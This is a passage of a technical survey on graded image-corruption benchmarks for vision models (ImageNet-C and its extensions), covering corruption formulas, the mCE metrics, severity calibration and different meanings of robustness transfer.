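# Graded image corruption benchmarks and how far robustness to one degradation carries over to others

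## Image corruptions with adjustable strength, and three meanings of transfer

An image corruption is a degradation that a computer program applies to a digital photograph, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, without changing what the photograph shows. Computer vision researchers use corruptions to test how well image-recognition software handles poor pictures. Each corruption has an adjustable strength, so a tester can degrade the same photograph slightly or almost beyond recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) released the best-known collection, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.

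Testers cannot try every degradation that a camera will meet, so they need to know how well a good result on one corruption predicts performance on others. Researchers use "transfer" to mean that robustness to one corruption carries over to another corruption, to a degradation that nobody simulated, or to real conditions, such as rain on a lens. Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for the others.

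### How classifiers and detectors learn, and how testers score them

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "heron". Current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple calculations controlled by millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a network on batches of images that people have already labelled. For each batch, the training program measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Testers then run the network on images not used in training. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's highest-ranked label is correct. Accuracy on unaltered test images is called clean accuracy.

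An object detector also has to locate things. It returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence value, and it learns from images on which annotators have drawn boxes by hand. Testers decide whether a predicted box is a hit by computing intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and hand-drawn boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. Precision is the fraction of predicted boxes that are hits, and recall is the fraction of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision, so testers summarise the trade-off as average precision (AP), roughly the mean precision across all levels of recall. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) counts a box as a hit at an IoU of 50% on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. On the larger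 COCO collection, it averages AP over IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%, so boxes that fit more closely score higher. Blurring an image can therefore lower a detector's COCO score even when the detector labels every object correctly, because its boxes fit less closely.

A model can easily score well on new test images only when they resemble its training images. Statisticians call the source of the images a distribution, so images unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, give lighting and camera quality as examples of possible differences, and note that models developed on clean images typically do much worse on corrupted ones.

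The standard remedy is augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of the training images, such as rotated, recoloured or noisy ones, and keep the labels. But if developers know which corruptions the test contains, they can add those to the training data, and a high score then shows only that the network can handle corruptions it was trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers not to train on the corruptions in their benchmark.

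### Four corruptions written out

Write $x$ for an image whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A corruption is a function $c(x, s)$ that takes the image and a severity $s$, a numbered strength setting usually running from 1 to 5, and returns an altered image of the same size. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a page on the public index of Python software, documents a function of just this form: a user supplies an image, the name of a corruption and a whole number for severity. Behind each number stands a physical or statistical parameter. YAMLE, a software package whose corruption code adapts the original ImageNet-C program, has these settings for full-size images:

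| Corruption | Parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation $\sigma$ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | photon scale $\lambda$ | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Defocus blur | disc radius $R$, in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| JPEG compression | quality $q$ | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

**Gaussian noise** adds a separate random number to every pixel value $x_i$:

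$$x'_i = \mathrm{clip}(x_i + n_i), \qquad n_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where "clip" cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. The corruption imitates electronic noise. EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association, models the noise from a sensor's read-out and amplifier circuits in its camera standard as normally distributed and independent of the signal. Such noise is just as large in a dim scene as in a bright one, so it matters most when light is scarce.

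**Shot noise**, or Poisson noise, comes from light itself. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that lands on a pixel during an exposure fluctuates by chance. The program imitates this by drawing a random count:

$$x'_i = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda x_i)}{\lambda}\right).$$

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so before clipping $x'_i$ has mean $x_i$ and variance $x_i/\lambda$. Here $\lambda$ acts as the number of photons that a fully bright pixel collects, so a smaller $\lambda$ gives a noisier image. At severity 3, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.20 for a mid-grey pixel (0.5) and about 0.06 for a dark one (0.05), whereas Gaussian noise at the same severity has a standard deviation of 0.18 for both.

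A real sensor produces both kinds of noise at once, and EMVA adds their variances. Its model treats the noise at each pixel as independent of its neighbours, and EMVA warns that the model no longer holds once camera software has reconstructed colours, removed noise or sharpened edges. The corruption programs add independent noise to finished photographs, which have usually been through that processing already. The simulated noise therefore resembles raw sensor noise more than the noise in a poor snapshot.

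**Defocus blur** imitates a lens set to the wrong distance. Rays from a point at the focus distance meet at one spot on the sensor. Rays from a point nearer or farther meet behind or in front of the sensor and spread over a small disc, which *Depth from Defocus via Direct Optimization* (2026) illustrates with a simple lens diagram. By the approximation in *FlashReFocus* (2026), a paper on refocusing photographs after the fact, the diameter of that disc for an object at distance $Z$ is

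$$c(Z) \propto a\left|\frac{1}{Z} - \frac{1}{Z_f}\right|,$$

where $a$ is the diameter of the lens opening and $Z_f$ the focus distance. With the lens focused at 10 metres, an object at 5 metres blurs three times as widely as one at 15 metres. The corruption ignores distance. It convolves the whole image with one uniform disc, meaning that it replaces each pixel by the average of its neighbours within radius $R$:

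$$x'(i,j) = \sum_{u,v} h(u,v)\, x(i-u,\, j-v), \qquad h(u,v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\pi R^2} & \text{if } \sqrt{u^2+v^2} \le R,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Recent Progress in Image Deblurring* (2014) calls the uniform disc a crude approximation, valid where depth varies little across the scene. Real defocus often leaves a sharp object against a blurred background, which no single $R$ can reproduce. *FlashReFocus* lists other things the disc omits, including the shape of the lens opening and the way near objects hide far ones. At severity 5 the disc is about 21 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels across.

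**JPEG compression** imitates damage from storage and transmission, such as when video is compressed for a low-bandwidth radio link. *Robust Image Identification for Double-Compressed and Resized JPEG Images* (2018) describes the encoding in five steps. The encoder separates brightness from colour and stores the colour more coarsely. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then represents each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from uniform grey to fine checks, where a coefficient $S(u,v)$ gives the strength of each pattern. It divides each coefficient by a step size $Q(u,v)$ and rounds to the nearest whole number, $S_q(u,v) = \mathrm{round}(S(u,v)/Q(u,v))$. Finally, it packs the rounded numbers into a compact code without further loss. Rounding causes most of the damage, because the decoder can multiply by $Q(u,v)$ but can't recover what was rounded off.

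The quality setting $q$ controls the step sizes. In the formula that *Generating Images with Sparse Representations* (2021) takes from the Independent JPEG Group, a fixed table $T$ supplies the base steps, and

$$Q = \left\lfloor \frac{k(q)\,T + 50}{100} \right\rfloor, \qquad k(q) = \begin{cases} 5000/q & q < 50,\\ 200 - 2q & q \ge 50.\end{cases}$$

JPEG compression at quality 50 uses the standard quantization table unchanged, and quality 25, which is severity 1 in the corruption, doubles the table's step sizes. At quality 7, the step for a block's uniform component grows from 16 to 114. That component equals eight times the block's average brightness, so the average can change only in jumps of about 14 grey levels out of 256, and smooth sky turns into visible tiles. The steps for fine patterns are larger still, so faint texture rounds to zero and disappears.

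### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Corruption tests measure something different from the better-known tests with adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly in order to fool one particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the two side by side. For a classifier $f$, images $x$ with correct labels $y$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a set $C$ of corruptions, corruption robustness is

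$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right],$$

the probability of a correct answer, averaged over corruptions. (The printed formula has a misplaced bracket, corrected here.) Adversarial robustness is often written

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\; \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big),$$

the probability of a correct answer under the most harmful small change $\delta$. The budget $b$ limits the size of $\delta$; with $p = \infty$, for instance, it caps the change to any single pixel value. Read literally, this formula applies one $\delta$ to every image, whereas attackers usually compute a fresh one for each.

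Because a corruption does not depend on the classifier under test, testers can generate the corrupted images once and run every candidate system on the same files, while an attacker has to search for a new $\delta$ against each system. However, an average can hide failure on one corruption. A classifier that scores 95% on nine corruptions and 5% on a tenth still averages 86%. The average also depends on how much weight each corruption gets. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the weights as an approximation to real-world frequency, but their benchmark weights all corruptions equally, even though a camera on a foggy coast would not encounter them equally often.

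### Why testers like corruptions

In a designed experiment, a factor is a condition that the experimenter varies on purpose, and its levels are the settings it takes. An image corruption can be treated as a factor. Defocus blur, for example, has six ordered levels, consisting of the unaltered image and five severities of blur. Testers can combine several corruptions in a factorial design, which tests the levels of one factor together with the levels of another.

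Corrupted images also need no new annotation. Noise, compression and defocus do not change what an object is or where it appears in the frame, so the existing labels and boxes still apply. Applying the four corruptions above at five severities to 1,000 labelled photographs yields 20,000 labelled test images. Every level contains the same scenes, so a drop in accuracy between levels comes from the corruption. Photographs taken on foggy days also tend to differ in place, season and traffic, so a drop in accuracy on them may have other causes. Michaelis and colleagues point out that data for unusual weather are also hard to get.

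Severity numbers rank the strengths of a single corruption, but they are not comparable across corruptions or image sizes. Blur at severity 3 is not necessarily as harmful as noise at severity 3. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, YAMLE sets Gaussian noise at severity 5 to a standard deviation of 0.10, which lies between severities 1 and 2 for full-size images. The assumption that corruption leaves an image's label unchanged also weakens at the highest severities, where Hendrycks and Dietterich describe some of their corruptions as "pulverizing".

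### Three meanings of transfer

Suppose a tester scores three classifiers, P, Q and R, on clean photographs, simulated noise, simulated defocus blur, and photographs that a real camera took out of focus. The tester also retrains P with noisy copies of its training images. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Simulated noise | Simulated defocus | Real defocus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
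| P | 70 | 40 | 35 | 52 |
| Q | 80 | 50 | 45 | 48 |
| R | 90 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| P, retrained with noise | 70 | 65 | 35 | 52 |

Score agreement holds between noise and blur if, across many models, those that do well on one also do well on the other. It holds here because R beats Q and Q beats P on both. Training transfer holds if training on one corruption improves accuracy on another. It fails here because retraining P with noise gained 25 points on noise and none on blur. Simulation-to-real transfer holds if results on simulated corruptions predict results on images degraded by real cameras, optics or weather. It also fails here because P ranks last of the three original models on simulated defocus but first on real defocus.

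If retraining with noise had raised P's score on simulated blur from 35% to 50%, training transfer would hold, even if Q and R had swapped their blur scores so that the rankings no longer agreed. Simulation-to-real transfer also has weaker and stronger forms. Real-defocus scores of 60%, 70% and 80% for P, Q and R would preserve the ranking and so help a buyer choose, but the simulated scores would underestimate field accuracy by 25 points.

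Score agreement can exist without training transfer. Score agreement is a correlation across models, and a common cause such as general skill at recognising objects can produce it. In the table, P, Q and R all lose 30 points to noise and 35 to blur, so R ranks first on both corruptions only because its clean accuracy was higher. Training transfer describes what happens when a developer changes one model and holds the rest fixed. A developer choosing augmentations needs evidence of training transfer. A tester who wants to drop blur from a long test because noise already ranks the candidates needs score agreement, and one who hopes to replace some field trials with simulation needs simulation-to-real transfer.

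Published findings differ by the kind of transfer studied. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that models with similar clean error rates had fairly similar errors on the individual corruptions, a form of score agreement, and concluded that gains in accuracy explained most of the improvement under corruption. Michaelis and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in which further training on one type of corruption did not help on others. However, Mintun and colleagues found training transfer in a small experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained models with one kind of augmentation at a time, overlaying several altered copies of each image, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the augmentations contained. Geometric changes such as shifts clearly helped, but colour changes did not. Overlaid copies of a shifted image look much like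 motion blur, so the gain may come more from that resemblance than from any general robustness.

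## Benchmarks that apply graded corruptions

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from ImageNet-C or benchmarks that copy its design. Most later findings therefore depend partly on how these benchmarks choose corruptions, set their strengths and average the results.

### The design of ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers reserve 50,000 of the photographs, called the validation set, for testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, which fall into four groups, to each of these images at five severities. This makes 75 test conditions and 3.75 million corrupted images.

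| Group | Types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Wrong focus, a frosted pane, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing toward the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour, stretching of small image regions, an enlarged low-resolution image, compression |

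Where possible, the program also varies each corruption between images at the same severity. For example, each image gets its own fog pattern. The published files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the Gaussian-noise images have slight compression artifacts.

Hendrycks and Dietterich made four more corruption types, one per group, for tuning a method before testing it. Speckle noise is stronger in brighter pixels. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, giving nearer ones more weight. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturate makes colours stronger or weaker. Tuning and testing are not fully separate, because speckle noise resembles shot noise and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur. Mintun and colleagues later built ImageNet-C-bar from ten corruptions that look different from the original ones.

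The rule against training on the test corruptions has loosened. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), the superseded first version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich prohibited training on any of the 75 conditions. In 2019 they only discouraged it and asked researchers who do it to say so. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary augmentations such as cropping and mirroring. Uniform noise differs from Gaussian noise, one of the test corruptions, only in how the random values are distributed, so a developer can follow the rule and still train on nearly the same distortion.

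### Corruption error and its average

A tester first records a classifier's top-1 error, the share of images it labels wrongly, on the clean images. The tester then records $E_{s,c}^f$, the error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Averaging over the five severities gives

$$\bar E_c^f = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f .$$

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the error of a reference model, AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error (CE) is

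$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}} = \frac{\bar E_c^f}{\bar E_c^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs. Both usually appear as percentages, with AlexNet at 100 by definition, and lower is better. An mCE of 76.7 means that a classifier makes on average 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet. It doesn't mean that the classifier gets 76.7% of the images wrong.

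Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any reference model will do, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is simply the average error. But the choice does change the weights. Written out,

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \sum_{c} w_c\,\bar E_c^f, \qquad w_c = \frac{1}{15\,\bar E_c^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

so a corruption counts for more the better AlexNet coped with it. AlexNet's average error was 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise. Cutting a model's error by one percentage point on brightness therefore improves its mCE 1.6 times as much as the same cut on impulse noise. Two models with similar scores could change places under a different reference.

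### What the average hides: ResNet-50

ResNet-50, a 2015 network that researchers still use as a baseline, has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich publish AlexNet's average error on each corruption, and multiplying that error by ResNet-50's CE gives ResNet-50's error. The products in the last column may be off by up to half a point because the published CEs are rounded to whole numbers.

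| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 70.9 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73.3 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 76.6 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 61.5 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 73.5 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61.3 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 63.8 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 67.6 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54.1 |
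| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32.2 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 60.6 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 54.9 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55.3 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 46.7 |

ResNet-50's CEs range from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur, and its error rates across the corruptions range from 32% to 77%. On average it mislabels about 61% of the corrupted images. It makes more than twice as many errors on snow as on brightness, though both belong to the weather group, so the group's average is a poor guide to its performance on either.

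A higher CE also doesn't mean that a model makes more errors on a corruption. Elastic transformation has the second-highest CE in the table, at 85, but ResNet-50 makes fewer errors on it than on contrast, which has a CE of 71. AlexNet coped fairly well with elastic transformation, which left less room for improvement. Readers can use the CEs to compare models, but they need the last column to know when a system will fail.

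Averaging over severities also hides how the error rate changes with severity. A model with a 50% error rate at every severity has the same CE as one whose error rate rises from 10% to 90% in steps of 20 points, although only the second is safe to use in mild conditions.

Averaging over many corruption types exposes remedies that help with one corruption at the expense of others. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-removal program on the images before ResNet-50 classified them, the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They thought the program probably also smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise, and that this harm outweighed the gains on noisy ones. Evening out local contrast instead, with further training on images treated the same way, lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 74.5.

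### Why relative mCE showed no gain from AlexNet to ResNet

A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate on clean images. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich also measure how much a classifier loses when the images get worse:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)} = \frac{\bar E_c^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f}{\bar E_c^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}} .$$

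The relative mCE is the average relative corruption error over the 15 corruption types. A value above 100 means that corruption raises the classifier's error rate by more percentage points than it raises AlexNet's.

ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0. AlexNet's error rises 35.4 points, from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 78.9% on corrupted ones. ResNet-50's rises 37.1 points, from 23.9% to about 61.0%, which is 1.05 times AlexNet's increase. ResNet-50 was about 20 points better than AlexNet on clean images and about 18 points better on corrupted ones, so nearly all of its advantage under corruption was already present without it. The difference is larger for JPEG compression, where AlexNet's error rises 17.2 points and ResNet-50's about 22.8, a relative CE of 132, even though ResNet-50 has the lower error on JPEG images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself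 had barely changed between the two networks.

That conclusion depends on counting the loss in percentage points. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of clean images correctly, so it has less accuracy to lose, and it already misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise. Measured as the share of clean accuracy that survives corruption, AlexNet keeps 37% (21.1 out of 56.5) and ResNet-50 keeps 51% (39.0 out of 76.1), which makes ResNet-50 clearly more robust. Both measures are valid, but relative mCE penalises the more accurate of two systems for having more accuracy to lose.

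The finding also doesn't hold for every network of the time. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, has a slightly lower clean error (22.9%), an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6%) but a lower mCE (73.4). In both cases, a change in the network's design improved robustness in a way that clean accuracy doesn't explain.

### Extensions to other images and tasks

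CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruption types at five severities to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels and quick to process, so researchers often try methods on them first. In the 2018 version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that results on such small images did not predict robustness on larger ones. A ranking of methods on CIFAR-10-C is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on images from a camera with millions of pixels.

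The 2019 paper also introduced ImageNet-P, which tests how stable a classifier's predictions are. Each test image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames that changes gradually, for instance by tilting. The score is based on how often the predicted label changes between frames, again relative to AlexNet. Models can rank differently on ImageNet-P and ImageNet-C. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, does better than VGG-19 on ImageNet-C (mCE 84.7 against 88.9) but worse on ImageNet-P, where its mean flip rate is 72.8% of AlexNet's, against 66.9% for VGG-19.

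Michaelis and colleagues extended the corruptions to object detection with COCO-C, PASCAL-C and Cityscapes-C, which uses street scenes. They adapted the code to images of varying size, increased the set from 15 types to 19, and applied every type at every severity to every image (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026, *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*). COCO's validation set has 5,000 images, so 19 types at five severities make 475,000 test images. The four added types are the ones Hendrycks and Dietterich had set aside for tuning, so a developer who tunes a detector on them and then reports an average over all 19 has tuned on part of the test.

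Öksüz and colleagues (2023) used the same 19 corruption types but gave each image only one corruption at one severity, in rotation. This takes far less computing time. Applied to 5,000 images, however, it would leave about 53 images for each of the 95 conditions. Each condition would also contain different scenes, so chance differences between scenes could be mistaken for an effect of the corruption. Two other groups have published variants of COCO-C, one with simulated camera faults and one with corruptions of parts of an image. A COCO-C score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper identifies the version.

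Elastic transformation also complicates detection benchmarks because it moves parts of the image but leaves the hand-drawn boxes in place. Becker and colleagues point out that some of the resulting drop in accuracy comes from boxes that no longer fit the objects. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for estimating the number of people in a photograph, handles this by moving the marked head positions along with the image wherever a corruption shifts them.

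Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel. Testers can corrupt the models' test images in the same way, since noise or fog leaves each pixel's label valid. Cityscapes already has pixel labels for street scenes. Elastic transformation is a problem here as it is in detection, and probably a worse one, because a shift of a few pixels changes the correct labels all along an object's edge.

Becker and colleagues list further extensions. Flir-C and LLVIP-C apply ImageNet-C-style corruptions to thermal images for infrared detection. Dong and colleagues (2023) defined 27 types of corruption for 3D object detectors and applied them to three driving datasets. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on very large image collections, has six new types of corruption at five severities.

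Kar and colleagues (2022) addressed a weakness of the original corruptions, which treat a photograph as a flat picture. They derived 20 corruptions from the geometry of the scene, and ImageNet-3DCC is the version for ImageNet. Depth matters for fog and defocus in particular. In the standard physical model of fog, a pixel that shows an object at distance $d$ takes the value

$$x' = x\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}),$$

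where $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ its density. A nearby car stays visible while a distant one fades. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern that takes no account of distance, so it can hide the near car and spare the far one. A depth-aware corruption needs a depth value for every pixel, which ordinary photographs lack, and errors in estimating depth will carry over into the simulated fog.

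### Recent scores

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use ImageNet-C to test methods added to a classifier, and they report accuracy or other measures instead of mCE. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied networks that keep adjusting to unlabelled images after deployment. They tested only at severity 5 and averaged over the 15 corruption types. The highest ImageNet-C accuracy was 49.0%, for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches), while adapted versions of ResNet-50 reached at most 37.5%. On CIFAR-10-C the best result was 78.3%, for the larger ResNet-101. These networks date from 2015 and 2020, and the study aimed to judge how far a network's stated confidence can be trusted, so 49.0% is a lower bound on what current models can do at severity 5.

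Recent work still finds a spread between corruption types. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) studies classifiers that return a set of possible labels, sized so that it should contain the right one with a chosen probability. The threshold for including a label is set using clean images. On ImageNet-C, the classifier returned an empty set for 6.3% of brightness images at severity 3 and 75.7% of contrast images at severity 5. An operator would notice the failure on contrast because the classifier would usually give no answer, but an average over corruptions would show only a moderate decline.

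### What a severity number measures

Becker and colleagues at Fraunhofer IOSB measured how much the damage can differ between corruptions with the same severity number. They used 59 corruption programs from three families. Nineteen follow ImageNet-C. Another 24 come from research on image quality, which aims to model how people perceive damage, and their severity steps are meant to look roughly even to a viewer. The other 16 imitate real camera faults, such as a broken focus motor or a loose data cable. They compared each corrupted image with its original using three measures.

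Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the images pixel by pixel. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a lower value means more damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, the setting for severity 1, has an MSE of 0.0064 and so a PSNR of 21.9 dB. The measured value is 22.3 dB, slightly higher because clipping at black and white removes some of the noise.

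Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by their average brightness, their contrast and how closely their patterns match:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the pixels in a window, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two images, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. Identical images score 1. The third measure, LPIPS, feeds both images to a trained neural network and computes the distance between the network's internal responses. This distance is 0 for identical images and rises as they look more different.

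| Corruption | PSNR (dB) at severity 1 / 3 / 5 | LPIPS at severity 1 / 3 / 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 / 15.8 / 10.6 | 0.329 / 0.513 / 0.664 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 / 22.2 / 20.7 | 0.276 / 0.428 / 0.534 |
| Fog | 13.9 / 12.3 / 11.8 | 0.206 / 0.311 / 0.404 |
| JPEG | 28.1 / 26.7 / 24.4 | 0.215 / 0.286 / 0.416 |
| Elastic | 14.4 / 18.7 / 18.2 | 0.424 / 0.207 / 0.404 |
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C family | 27.5 / 22.9 / 20.8 | 0.171 / 0.402 / 0.544 |
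| Gaussian blur, image-quality family | 50.0 / 27.4 / 21.3 | 0.000 / 0.161 / 0.491 |

The same severity number can mean different amounts of damage. By LPIPS, JPEG at severity 5 is about as damaging as Gaussian noise at severity 2 (0.419). Gaussian blur at severity 3 in the image-quality family matches severity 1 in the ImageNet-C family, and at severity 1 in the image-quality family it leaves the picture unchanged. Within a single corruption, a higher severity can even be milder than a lower one. Elastic transformation is milder at severity 3 than at severity 1 by both measures, and the simulated fault in a camera's gamma correction (its adjustment of mid-tones) is almost invisible at severity 2 but plain at severity 1.

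The measures also rank corruptions differently. By PSNR, fog at severity 1 is far worse than JPEG at severity 5, but by LPIPS it is only half as bad. Fog shifts the brightness of nearly every pixel but leaves many shapes recognisable. No single scale can therefore order all corruptions by strength, and Becker and colleagues present their measurements as descriptions of the damage, not as predictions of how hard the images will be for a detector.

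Some of their figures should be treated with caution. The image-quality version of JPEG has a PSNR of 0.5 dB at severity 5, which corresponds to an MSE of 0.89 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. Compression doesn't cause errors that large, which would require turning most of the picture from black to white or the reverse, so either the program or the measurement is probably faulty. Five of the 24 image-quality corruptions stay at 50 dB at every severity, meaning no measurable change. The SSIM figures also look inconsistent between families. At severity 5 the two Gaussian blurs are close by PSNR and LPIPS, but 1 − SSIM is 0.032 for one and 0.393 for the other. These anomalies don't affect the comparisons within the ImageNet-C family or the PSNR and LPIPS figures for blur.

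Becker and colleagues then tested the detector YOLOv10-m on COCO's 5,000 validation images, applying one corruption at a time. At the same severity number, the ImageNet-C corruptions generally lowered its average precision more than the image-quality ones did, which fits ImageNet-C's purpose as a stress test. The simulated camera faults produced a different pattern, including abrupt failures that the usual corruptions don't reproduce. Becker and colleagues ran the same tests on YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR to check whether the trends held across designs. All four detectors were trained on COCO, so the results provide little evidence about detectors trained on other kinds of image.

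Their software partly solves this. A tester runs a corruption at all five severities on a few sample images and measures the damage with a chosen metric. The tester can then request a given amount of damage instead of a severity number, and the program picks the closest of the five settings. It can't produce a strength between two settings or beyond the strongest, and the result still depends on the metric.

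*CrowdCC* applies 23 corruptions at three severities. Its strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is weaker than ImageNet-C's severity 1 if both use a 0-to-1 pixel scale, as the figure suggests. But its blur of distant parts of the scene causes an average loss of performance, relative to clean images, of about 18% at the lightest setting and about 182% at the strongest. A model could therefore look robust to noise and fragile to blur largely because of where the benchmark's designers set the two scales.

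### Which severities to include

A study's conclusions can depend on which severities it includes. Nam and colleagues test only at severity 5. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) uses severities 2 and 4 for its synthetic images, which leaves out the strongest setting. Two models with the same average over all five severities could still score differently on either of these subsets.

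| Accuracy (%) at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of 1–5 | Mean of 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 65 | 55 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 57.5 |
| Model B | 60 | 56 | 52 | 47 | 35 | 50 | 53.8 |

At severity 5 alone, B wins by 15 points. Without severity 5, A wins by almost 4.

Testing only at severity 5 lowers all scores, and some images may no longer show anything recognisable. Errors on those images come from lost information, which no improvement to the model can recover. Repair methods also have the most room to help at this severity, so their gains may shrink in milder conditions. If two models are both close to guessing, their scores no longer reflect the real differences between them.

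Dropping severity 5 makes it safer to assume that the labels are still correct, but it raises the average score and hides where a model breaks down. It also removes too much from some corruptions and too little from others. For example, it removes JPEG compression at severity 5 but keeps Gaussian noise at severity 3, which is more damaging by both PSNR and LPIPS. For some corruptions, even severity 5 may not be strong enough. Becker and colleagues note that a detector can remain stable over the five standard levels and then fail sharply just beyond them.

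Pooling by severity number raises the same problem. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which studies classifiers that decline to answer when unsure, combines all 15 CIFAR-10-C corruption types at each severity into one test set. Each level therefore mixes mild and severe damage. Accuracy may still fall steadily from level 1 to level 5, but the curve doesn't show how a classifier responds to any one corruption as it gets stronger.

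## Experiments that train on one corruption and test on another

To test for training transfer directly, a developer can train one network on ordinary images and another on images with corruption A, keep everything else the same, and test both on corruption B. Training a third network on B itself helps show how much improvement was possible. A five-point gain from training on A is nearly complete transfer if training on B gains six points, but very little if training on B gains forty.

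These experiments have produced conflicting results since 2016. Some researchers found that a network trained on one type of noise performs very poorly on another, while others found that training on noise helps with many corruptions that look nothing like it. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how strong the training corruption was and whether the network had learned to recognise objects before it saw corrupted images.

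### Defocus, camera shake and motion blur

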